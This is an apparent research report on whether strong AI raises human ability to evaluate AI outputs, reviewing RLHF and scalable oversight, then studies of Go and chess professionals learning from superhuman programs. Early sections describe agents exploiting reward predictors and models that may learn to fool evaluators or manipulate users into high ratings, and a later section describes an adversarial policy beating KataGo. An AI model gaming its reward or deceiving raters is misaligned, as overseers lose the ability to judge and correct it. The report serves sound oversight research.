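# Do strong AI systems raise the ceiling of human understanding and evaluation?

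## Why AI training relies on human judgement, and the assumption that this judgement is fixed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn by predicting text. People then compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But at some tasks AI systems are now superhuman, meaning they outperform the best people. For about a decade, safety researchers have worried about what happens to training once the answers are too hard for people to judge.

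Much of their work assumes that the people judging AI stay the same as it improves. This assumption can be checked, because people have had superhuman chess and Go programs for years, and strong AI in mathematics more recently, and may have learned from them.

### How human ratings train a model

The usual way to train AI on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores "cleaned the table properly" or "gave a helpful answer", so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a program learn the score from people's judgements.

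The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. While the agent (the program in training) acted, a person watched pairs of video clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare. Meanwhile, a neural network called the reward predictor learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained on the predictor's rewards. Because the predictor replaced the person nearly all the time, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Contractors who spent three to five seconds on each comparison could train the agent on most of the standard tasks in 30 minutes to five hours, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach it a backflip.

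The mathematics is short. The predictor gives each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, and the chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts the predictor until it assigns as high a probability as possible to the choices people made. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap in points between two players predicts who will win.

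Suppose clip 1 is better, and raters pick it with probability p. The reward gap R₁ − R₂ that best fits their choices is ln(p/(1 − p)). This gap is about 2.2 if raters are right 90% of the time, and about 0.4 if they are right 60% of the time. At 50% the gap is zero, so the reward doesn't push the agent towards the better behaviour. Below 50% the gap is negative, and training pushes the agent towards the worse behaviour.

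Developers came to train chatbots in roughly this way, using written answers instead of video clips. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, and says it shifts a model's text towards what human evaluators rate more highly. Whether this also makes the text better depends on how well the evaluators judge it.

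### When the rater is wrong

A model can earn reward it doesn't deserve by exploiting the reward predictor or the person rating its behaviour, and only exploitation of the predictor has an easy remedy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward predictor and trained a new agent on it. The predicted reward kept climbing while the real game score plummeted, because the agent had found behaviour that the predictor overrated. The remedy is to keep collecting ratings during training, so that a person can notice such behaviour and rate it poorly. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons stopped their agents from exploiting the predictor in this way.

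But the person has to see the trick. If it fools them too, further ratings reinforce the predictor's mistake. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Such judges have to go by what is visible, perhaps the tidy layout or the confident comments, so training rewards those features. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, predicted in his blog post *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that models will at some point learn to fool their human evaluators.

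*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters may also give poor marks to correct answers they cannot follow, which would discourage the model from producing anything beyond their understanding. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move known as Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and if people had instead graded its moves one at a time, training might well have removed that move.

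Random rating errors average out over enough ratings. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 model allows for them by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which means a wrong pick about one time in twenty even when the difference is obvious. Errors that most raters share do not average out, however many ratings a developer buys. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses these shared errors in "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It predicts that AI research on such tasks will contain errors that nobody detects, even if no AI attempts sabotage.

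### Scalable oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the task of making good use of limited human attention in training. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Inspecting the office thoroughly after every attempt takes too long, so training has to rely on a quicker check that doesn't fully match what the user wants. At this stage the main difficulty was time, since a person who inspected the office for long enough could still judge the robot's work.

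In 2018, Christiano and colleagues described a harder problem. In tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, no single person can take in enough information to judge what an agent is doing. Economic policy could be judged by measuring growth several years later, but this would make training very slow. Leike and colleagues added the examples of machine code, folded proteins, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

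Both groups proposed using AI to help the evaluator. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei in 2018, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper in the next round. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike's group, an assistant trained on an easier task helps a person judge a harder one. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the assistant might summarise the plot and check the spelling for the person rating the book. A slightly earlier 2018 proposal has two models debate in front of a human judge. In later work, models write critiques that point a person to possible flaws.

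The term has since widened, and AISI's agenda applies it to the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can't efficiently judge it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, prefers the term "amplified oversight" and aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for its output. A method could in principle produce feedback that good even if everyone involved understood rather little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

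### The argument from a fixed evaluator

Behind these proposals is an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Training depends on people's judgement of AI outputs.
2. People's ability to judge does not grow.
3. Outputs get harder to judge as AI improves.
4. So beyond some point, people's ratings stop carrying information about which outputs are good.

AI training's dependence on human judgement is well supported. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) finds such judgements at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system. The argument doesn't apply where a program can score the result, because nobody needs to rate it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave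 chess as an easy case, because you can look at who won without understanding the strategy.

It is also hard to dispute that outputs get harder to judge. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and expect supervision to become more difficult as AI moves further beyond it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that AI agents now carry out chains of actions too long for people to approve each one. Bodkin and colleagues think that the volume of output may overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces anything an expert couldn't understand, and they cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. A rating is uninformative for training whether the rater lacks skill or time, but the two problems need different solutions. More skill helps a reviewer who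 has too much code to check only if it also makes the reviewer faster.

Leike explicitly claims that people's ability to judge stays fixed. In the 2023 talk, he sketched a graph of AI progress against task difficulty. As AI improves, it can tackle harder tasks, but the difficulty that people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the AI's tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. He gave no measurements for the line showing what people can evaluate. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) told the audience that they had all seen "this diagram", apparently the same one, and moved on.

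Elsewhere the claim mostly sits in the set-up, where nobody has to defend it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes how early mathematical work on oversight modelled the two sides. The human could solve only problems in the class P, meaning those that a computer can solve in a practical amount of time, while the AI could solve problems in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe to be far larger. The human's class is part of the definition, so no amount of contact with the AI can change it. Iterated amplification likewise puts all the growth in the model. In the 2018 experiments, which used five toy tasks such as finding the distance between two points in a network, a hand-written algorithm even played the part of the human. It could not have learned anything from its helpers. (The authors say plainly that these experiments shed no light on whether people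 can break up real problems.)

Some researchers dispute the assumption that human judgement is fixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) criticize standard methods for deciding when an AI should hand a case to a person because they treat people as "static oracles". Their own raters, who checked facts in AI-written sentences, got better with practice. Taken literally, the assumption is therefore false for at least one task, although improvement with practice is modest and may have nothing to do with the AI. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) goes much further and treats oversight as a capacity, spread across society, that people can develop and that stays useful as technologies change. But it is a proposal about governance and doesn't establish how much anyone's judgement can improve.

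Leike's flat line assumes more than the argument needs. If people's judgement improves but the outputs get harder to judge at a faster rate, the ratings still stop being informative, only later. Evidence that people have learned something from AI would therefore refute the strict claim that judgement is fixed, but it would undermine the conclusion only if the learning were quick enough. The argument also needs an assumption that is usually left out, which is that judgement aided by good tools will fall behind too. People don't have to judge alone in training, and good tools could raise the limit of what they can evaluate even if their unaided limit stayed the same. Scalable oversight is meant to achieve this.

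### What "raising the ceiling" could mean

In this report, the *evaluation ceiling* is the hardest output that a person, or a person with given tools, can judge reliably better than chance. *Unaided ability* is what a person can do or judge without using AI at that moment, including with skills they learned from AI earlier. *Assisted evaluation* is human judgement made with AI help, such as a list of possible flaws, some evidence, or candidate answers. *Understanding* means that a person can explain why an output is right and use that reason in a new case.

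The assumption that human judgement is fixed could fail if people get better at evaluating on their own, get better at evaluating with assistance, or come to understand more. It could also become irrelevant for some outputs because a machine certifies them. The clearest example is a formal proof, which is written so that a computer program can check every step.

Three people using a chess engine illustrate how these differ. Suppose the engine recommends giving up a rook, and the first player works through the position until she sees that the sacrifice opens a line to the king that the defender can't close in time. This improves both her understanding and her unaided ability. She can now explain the move, and she will probably recognise the idea in other positions and reject it when the defender does have time.

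The second player memorises the move. If the same position comes up, he plays it as well as she does, and nobody could tell them apart from that game alone. Once his opponent tries something different, the memorised move no longer helps him. He can handle one more position unaided, but his understanding has not improved.

A chess spectator who reads the engine's score on a screen can correctly announce that White is winning. With the engine running, this spectator may judge positions better than a grandmaster without one. The spectator's assisted evaluation is very good, but all of its accuracy comes from the engine. The spectator loses that accuracy when the engine is off, and is wrong whenever the engine is wrong. The score also doesn't certify that White is winning, because it is an estimate by a much stronger player and not a checked proof, which would hold no matter who or what wrote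 it.

These cases also mix up doing a task and judging it, which need separate measurements. The 2017 experiments depended on the difference, since their aim was to train behaviour that people could recognise but couldn't demonstrate. If a player's own moves improve after years with an engine, that is evidence about how well she plays. The test that matters for RLHF is whether she can now pick the better of two moves by players stronger than herself.

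The ceiling may also belong to a group. When Jain and colleagues had people check 1,918 sentences without assistance, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time on average, while the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The vote was more accurate because the raters made different mistakes, not because anyone had learned anything. Groups can also divide the work. Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to a company where each manager evaluates only their own staff, but which as a whole can solve problems that no member could even evaluate in a short time. A group's ceiling can therefore rise without any individual's rising, or because one member understands something and explains it to the others. As described earlier, though, voting doesn't correct mistakes that most of the voters share.

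### What would count as evidence

A test of unaided ability has to be done without the AI and on problems people haven't seen, or they could do well just by remembering the answers. It also needs a comparison group that had no access to the AI, because people improve with practice anyway, and a second test some months later to see whether the skill lasts. To show whether the ceiling has risen, the test should use problems that these people couldn't reliably judge before.

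Hard tasks often have no answer key, but assisted evaluation can still be tested on them. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended taking a real answer from a model, making a second version with a planted flaw, and showing an evaluator one of the two at random. Some evaluators get AI help and others don't, and the experimenter counts how often each group finds the flaw. One weakness of this method is that planted flaws may be unlike the ones a model produces by itself.

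However, outperforming an unaided person is an easy test, and the spectator with the engine passes it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) sets a better test, in which a person with structured help should outperform both the model alone and a person who consults the model without any special procedure. Across its two studies, the assisted groups showed no overall advantage over these two baselines. The help may still have been useful to the people who received it, but a developer could have used the model's own verdicts without losing accuracy.

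With machine certification, the evidence concerns whether the checker accepts only correct work and whether it checked the statement people cared about. Someone still has to judge the second point. A successful check doesn't show whether anyone's judgement has improved.

Understanding is the hardest to measure, because people can sound as if they understand when they don't. Bodkin and colleagues propose something like a thesis defence for AI developers, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance. Together they must show a thorough grasp of its design and of how the implementation behaves. At least one of them has to understand each key aspect, but nobody has to understand all of them. They don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the field can't yet do that. People could rehearse for such an examination,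 as students do, so a stricter examiner would change one condition in the problem and ask what happens now, to check that they hadn't just memorised their answers.

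## What professional Go players learned from superhuman programs

Professional Go is a good test of whether people's unaided ability rises after they encounter a stronger system. Tournaments ban programs during play, so the moves show what players can do on their own. Move-by-move records of professional games go back centuries, and superhuman programs arrived suddenly enough that researchers can compare play before and after.

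In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board wins. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to search through, and before AlphaGo, programs played only as well as human amateurs. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, and DeepMind retired the program.

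DeepMind never released AlphaGo to players, but they could study records of its games, including 50 it had played against itself. In 2017, other developers used DeepMind's published methods to build programs that anyone could run, first an updated Leela and then Leela Zero. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost privately to AlphaGo some months before Lee did. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* recounts that he told Wired the games made him see Go completely differently, and that his world ranking rose sharply. This is one player's experience, but several research groups have since analyzed other players' game records.

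### Scoring seventy years of moves

The largest of these studies appeared in 2023. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their judge was KataGo, another superhuman program. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player actually made. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per move, or 58 billion in all. The quality of a move, in percentage points, is

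quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

Suppose Black is to play move 25. KataGo's choice would give Black a 54% chance of winning, and the move Black plays gives 51%. The quality of Black's move is therefore 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. KataGo's move would have scored 100. A player in a hopeless position can also score 100, because the measure compares the move only with the best one available.

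The team looked at the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found most of the learning. From 1950 to 2016 the yearly trend was nearly flat, which surprised them. Then it climbed. Leaving aside the novel moves described below, the average move after the arrival of superhuman AI was about 0.6 points better than before. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this adds up to roughly 18 points of winning chance that a professional used to give away in the opening and no longer does. (Opponents have improved too, so nobody wins 18% more games.)

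The analysis compares each player with the same player in other years, so a flat line for 66 years doesn't mean the standard of play stayed the same. The line would also have been flat if every generation had been stronger than the last but nobody had improved during a career. The same method makes the rise after 2016 more impressive, because it means that people who were already professionals got better.

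To measure novelty, the team found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. If an earlier game had begun with the same nine moves but none had begun with the same ten, then move 10 is the novel move, and the game's novelty score is 60 − 10 = 50. Unused sequences get scarcer as more games are played, so novel moves had been coming later. After 2016 and 2017, they came earlier again.

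Novel moves also improved more than others. Before superhuman AI they were about 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards only about 0.09 points worse. They had almost caught up in quality but were still slightly worse, so Scientific American's report that novel moves now contribute more to quality than familiar ones is true only of the improvement. Each game has a single novel move among the first 60, so the extra gain on those moves accounts for very little of the total. The study's title attributes better decisions to novelty, but the authors leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

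### Which players improved, and at what

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) used Leela Zero to score about 751,000 moves by 1,242 professionals from 2015 to 2019. They compared play before and after February 2017, when Leela adopted a method like AlphaGo's. In the first 30 moves, a professional's average move had been 2.47 points worse than the program's best. After February 2017 this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Before then, move quality had improved by only 0.007 points a quarter. The estimate compares players with their own earlier games and adjusts for the opponent, but it can't rule out that something else changed in professional Go around 2017. The researchers therefore also looked for players who had been more or less exposed to the programs.

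Nobody had recorded which professionals trained with programs, so the researchers used age and country as proxies. Players under 28, whom they expected to take up the programs more readily, improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older players. Players from China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players from Japan, where people had shown much less interest in AlphaGo. The evidence for this difference in interest includes Google searches, which are a poor measure for China because Google is blocked there. Before the release, the groups had followed parallel trends. Some older players and some Japanese players surely used the programs too, so these differences probably understate the effect of access.

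Large errors became rarer. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more. These errors were uncommon, about one for every eight games a player played, apparently because the count covers only the opening. After the release, the number fell by 0.055 per game, and the worst single mistake in a game became 1.4 percentage points smaller. The paper's introduction gives much larger reductions, which its results table doesn't support.

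*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the study, adds that professionals at every level improved, but weaker ones gained more than stronger ones. Players also chose the program's top-ranked move more often after the release, and this increase was larger among younger players.

The gains were concentrated in the opening. The younger players improved by 0.21 points more than the older ones over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.05 more over the first 180, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Choi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that players had the most to learn in the opening because it is the most uncertain part of the game. The other is repetition, since somebody who plays 100 training games meets similar openings 100 times but most middle-game positions only once. Repetition seems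 the better explanation. In Korean data, players lost the most per move in the middle of the game, so they didn't learn much there despite having plenty left to learn.

### Seeing the moves and seeing the evaluations

Those Korean data come from *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), which scored 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For 19 months after Lee's defeat, players could see what AlphaGo had played but couldn't consult it, and their moves hardly improved. The gap to the program narrowed clearly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out.

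The comparisons by age and country fit this timing, although Choi and colleagues measure from February 2017. For the rest of that year, the extra gains among young players and among Chinese and Korean players were small and uneven. From the first quarter of 2018, both stayed above 0.2 points.

South Korea's military service is the closest thing to a control group. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and they spend most of that time confined to base, without the time or the computers to train with Go programs. Shin and colleagues compared professionals who had been serving, and so had lacked access for at least six months, with those who had not. The conscripts showed no improvement. The others improved by 0.28 points per move relative to the conscripts after Leela Zero's release. Between AlphaGo's match and that release, the difference was 0.08 points and not statistically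 significant.

Conscripts also play at most one tournament a month, so they could have fallen behind through lack of practice. But among players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, service had no significant effect on the quality of their moves. This makes the result hard to explain except by access to the programs, and it is probably the best evidence in Go that the programs caused the improvement.

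According to the study, the conscripts missed the AI's "reasoning process", as opposed to its actions. That phrase is a generous description of what the software shows. Training software built on Leela Zero displays several candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the replies the program predicts. A player can try a different move and see how the estimate changes. The software doesn't explain its moves in words, and nobody extracts the program's concepts and teaches them to players. Researchers have since tried to do that in chess.

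Unlike AlphaGo's published games, the open programs could also supply as many games as anyone wanted and analyse a player's own losses. Players had also had longer to absorb the new ideas by the time these programs came out. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. The most important may be that players could compare their own moves with the program's, since this let them explore what would have happened if they had played differently. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said that players used to replay a game with their peers and argue over which move was the error, and that the programs had made this almost meaningless.

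### Memorised or understood?

Some of the improvement could come from players memorising the engine's moves, like the chess player in the earlier example who is lost when the opponent tries something else. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways in their 2023 study. They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. If players had only been copying the best moves, the remaining moves shouldn't have improved, but they did.

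By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could not have memorised the whole sequence from an earlier game. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose. Quality also rose for moves played just after the opponent departed from KataGo's recommendation, when a memorised line should have ended.

The researchers ran a similar test on the rise in novelty, to check whether players were copying moves that were new to human games but familiar from their training sessions. They generated 600,000 moves of a program playing itself and added them to the records as if they predated superhuman AI. The rise hardly changed.

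These tests rule out the crudest kind of memorising, but Go allows subtler kinds. Much of the opening consists of standard sequences called *joseki*, which players learn by heart and use in different corners and at different points in the game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example, though it doesn't make this point itself. Two games, from 1916 and 2017, diverge at the fourth move but later both contain the same run of five moves. By the 2023 study's measure, the second game had probably become unique long before that run ended, even though a player could have known all five moves by heart.

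The other tests have similar gaps. A move that KataGo ranks second may still be memorised, perhaps because a different program ranks it first. An opponent's departure from the best move may be common, with a standard punishment that any professional has looked up.

Players therefore probably learned a mixture of knowledge that applies only to specific positions and knowledge that transfers to new ones. Without some transfer, quality wouldn't have risen so widely. But general principles of good play should also help at move 100, and there was no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140 in the Korean data. That pattern fits knowledge of particular openings, including how to handle unusual replies, better than a deeper understanding of the whole game.

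### The program as examiner

All these studies score players against a program's evaluations, so a player who copies the program gets full marks. If the program tends to play moves that don't help anyone win, players who adopt those moves will appear to have improved. The program's estimates also reflect how a game between strong programs would go, so an advantage it reports may be worth little to a person who can't see how to use it.

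A program that beats everyone is still probably a good judge of most moves, and game results provide some evidence for this. In the 2020 study, winners' moves fell short of the program's by 3.43 points on average and losers' by 3.88, so the measure is weakly related to success between humans. Choi and colleagues also found that younger players, whose moves had improved more, started winning more, by about three percentage points. This finding is more useful because winning doesn't depend on Leela Zero's evaluation of the opening. Something else could have helped younger players during those years, but the result makes it less likely that the gains were purely a matter of style.

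People remain far below the programs. About 70% of the original gap in the first 30 moves remained after the release, even though players improved most in the opening. According to Beheim, no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, so the gap of 1,285 points implies about one human win in 1,600 games. This figure is only a rough guide, because researchers can measure such a high rating only by having programs play each other.

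These studies also measured how well professionals play, not how well they judge moves. Choosing a move involves comparing candidates, so professionals who choose better presumably judge ordinary positions better too. But none of the studies tested whether they could tell which of two moves by superhuman programs was stronger.

### After 2021

The 2023 study's record of move quality stops in 2021, and later work has mostly measured style. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Roughly, tension is high when many parts of the board depend on each other, so that one move can change the fate of several groups. The researchers treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network and use KataGo to estimate who will control each one. They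 then add a stone at random and link the points whose estimates shift together. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which grows when many points are strongly linked.

Tension in professional games peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level, close to Leela Zero's, so the change of style has lasted. Human players still make more errors as a game gets more complicated, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low throughout.

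I would hesitate to call the whole rise learning from AI, as the authors do.

The rise in tension began around 2008, when the best Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them. Tension is also a poor guide to skill, because among amateurs it falls as players get stronger. The measure shows that professionals now play more like the programs, but it doesn't show how much better they play.

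*PGD* (2022), which describes a large dataset of professional games, found that players matched AI's preferred moves far more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. If players all learn from the same few programs, they may also come to play alike and acquire the same blind spots.

The long history of openings is more reassuring. Beheim examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He measured diversity as the effective number of openings, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of games that begin with each opening. Ten equally common openings give a value of ten, which falls towards one as a single opening becomes dominant. Diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before Lee's defeat, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster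 than before AlphaGo.

This doesn't contradict the rise in novelty, because players can start with familiar moves and then try something new. But there are signs that the moves that follow are becoming less varied. After one popular pair of first moves, the variety of common continuations grew greatly in the internet era and shrank again in the AI era. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) notes that diversity was already falling before superhuman AI, while players were shifting from many small groups to a few large ones. Anyone who blames AI for uniform play therefore has to separate its influence from that of the networks through which players share ideas.

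### Beating a program with a weakness that another program found

The programs also have blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat the new program. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

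People could understand and use this trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. Other leading programs, including Leela Zero, had the same weakness. The programs that researchers use to grade professionals therefore misjudge these positions, though such rings are rare in normal games.

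Defences have only partly worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three: training on positions that contain the trick, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

Pelrine could recognise a serious misjudgement by a system that would easily beat him in an ordinary game. Machine help raised his evaluation ceiling for one kind of position, and he kept the skill after the help ended. He didn't need to become as strong as KataGo, since a person can learn to spot a particular flaw without matching the system's general ability. But the attacking program had to play a great many games against a fixed opponent to find the flaw, and the rules of Go automatically determined who won each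 one. Economic policies and research plans have no such rules for determining whether an attack has succeeded.

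## What chess players learned from engines and from ideas extracted from AlphaZero

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what they could learn from Go programs. Chess players have been doing the same with chess programs, which they call engines, since the 1970s. Researchers have also searched the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, for ideas that people lack, and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title.

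### Training with early chess computers

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. The first ones played like amateurs at best, but by 2000 the strongest had reached grandmaster level or better. Soviet players could hardly get one before 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive model and a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign ones out. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference in access to measure how the machines affected people's chess. They followed about 20,000 tournament players through more than 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000, and compared each player's ratings across years.

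Until 1977, ratings in the two regions followed the same trend. Western players then pulled ahead, and after 1989 the trends came together again. Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average, enough to lift a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Training with a computer probably raised ratings by more than that, because the study counts everyone in Western Europe as having access, whether or not they owned a machine.

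Much else changed for Soviet players around 1989, so the regional comparison alone can't show that computers caused the improvement. But early computers always opened the same way when they had the white pieces, so people who practised with them usually took White. In tournaments, Western players' moves improved more when they had White, as you'd expect if the computers were responsible, although the difference between White and Black was not statistically significant. The strength of the machines provides better evidence that computers were the cause. People learned mostly from computers that could beat them, so the gains went mainly to players rated below the best computer on sale that year, and reached better players as the machines improved.

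Players gained more from chess computers in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were scarcer. People with access to the computers also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

But players with access to computers were less likely than players without to turn an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that computers don't get tired or distracted, so people who trained with them saw fewer human mistakes and had less practice in exploiting them. Exploiting blunders is the closest thing the study measured to judging someone else's output, and it got worse while overall play got better.

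### Four decades of moves by the best players

Human chess was improving long before people could buy computers. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) covers 125 years of play and scores players' moves against an engine's. Nautilus reports that the 24,000 games in the study show steady improvement over the twentieth century. Medical Xpress (2020) adds that performance rose sharply in the 1990s, as players gained access to computer chess.

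Players began to peak at younger ages, and this shift was tied more closely to when they were born than to when they played. Strittmatter and colleagues cautiously suggest that greater experience could explain it, potentially because digital technology changed how people train. That technology could be engines, but it could also be databases of old games or the internet, which lets a child in a country with few strong players find opponents anywhere.

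*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) is a larger and newer study that looked directly for the effect of engines. For every year from 1985 to 2021, it covers the 20 highest-rated players overall, the 20 highest-rated under 20, and the 20 highest-rated over 65. The engine Stockfish scored more than 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. The study excludes the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level know by heart, and everything after move 60.

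Over these years, the top 20 players' accuracy rose along with the strength of the best engine that people could buy or download, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines improved their play, because almost any two things that grew between 1985 and 2021 would correlate. An abrupt improvement in play when engines improved would be more informative, and the researchers looked for one using a statistical model that estimates when a trend changes. They found a jump among juniors around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading at the same time, but no jump in accuracy among the top 20.

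That includes the years after 2017, when engines based on neural networks arrived. AlphaZero was never sold, but DeepMind published some of its games, and from 2018 anyone could run Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. The top players' accuracy even dipped in 2020 and 2021. Bilalic and Vaci's *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* had earlier reported gains from neural-network engines, based on 2.8 million moves, but the larger dataset did not confirm this finding.

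In Go, by contrast, professionals improved soon after neural-network programs became available. The difference is probably mainly because chess players had much less left to learn from such programs. Go professionals went very quickly from having no useful program to having a superhuman one. The best chess engine had matched the best human rating by 2006, and chess players had been studying with superhuman engines for over a decade when neural-network engines appeared.

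The studies also measured different parts of the game. Go professionals improved mostly in the opening, and the chess study leaves out the first ten moves. But chess players prepare well past move ten, so the omission is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results.

Players may also use engines to find unfamiliar positions rather than the best moves. TechSpot describes the value of steering a game into positions that engines rate as equal but that people don't yet know. A player who does this gains an advantage over a surprised opponent without playing more accurately. Both may well play less accurately, since the position is harder for each of them.

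Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013, changed his style without exceeding his earlier peak in accuracy. In 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said that its influence had made him a very different player. He began to give up pieces more often for long-term advantages, and he went 125 games without losing from July 2018 to October 2020. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best, but slightly less accurate than in 2012 and 2013.

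Even Carlsen is far behind the engines. Bilalić and colleagues put his rating at 2,851 and Stockfish's at more than 3,550. By the Elo formula, he could expect fewer than two points from 100 games against Stockfish.

### Looking inside AlphaZero

Players who consult an engine learn its evaluation of the positions they thought to ask about, and interpret it using ideas they already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find ideas that nobody had thought to ask about. It divides knowledge into what people and the machine share, what only people have, and what only the machine has, and gives AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of the last kind.

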